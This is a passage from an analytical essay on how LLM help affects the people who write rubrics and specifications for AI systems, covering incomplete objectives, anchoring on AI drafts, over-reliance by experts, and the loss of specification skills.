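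Revising the rubric works less well when the harm is slow, permanent or falls on people who can't complain. It also depends on someone recognising the result as a failure. If an LLM designs the owner's monthly report and includes only the average wait, the report will show an improvement. It will leave out the same objective as the rubric, so the owner won't get the evidence she needs to revise it.

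### Which findings apply to professional specifiers

Few of the people in the experiments on problem framing wrote rubrics or principles for a living, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to those who do. The finding that people's lists of objectives are incomplete probably does apply, since it held for the Seagate executives. People who write rubrics professionally can use colleagues and checklists to catch omissions, but there is no obvious reason they wouldn't forget objectives too.

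Seeing an AI's answer first probably influences professionals too, as it did the veterinary radiologists. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Experts seem especially likely to rely too much on AI in subjects just outside their own field, and a specifier who writes rubrics for many subjects will often be working in such subjects.

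The INSEAD result is harder to apply because the students had a short case study about an unfamiliar company. A professional who knows the situation could reject an LLM's routine account of the problem. Experience can even reverse a tool's effect, as it seems to have done with Camuffo and colleagues' specialised agents.

The elevator owner's rubric should express her own values, but a professional who writes a rubric for millions of users is supposed to represent the users' values too. An AI suggestion that moves the rubric away from the writer's own preferences could therefore improve it. To check whether it did, a developer would have to compare the rubric with what users want, as well as with what the writer wanted before seeing the AI's draft.

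Most of the tests of retained ability measured how well people learned something new, so their results apply mainly to newcomers. Specifiers who learned to write criteria before LLMs could may keep the skill for years, though the colonoscopy study suggests that experts can lose skills too. If their successors start every rubric from an AI draft, they may never learn the skill, and the team could seem to work well until its senior members leave.
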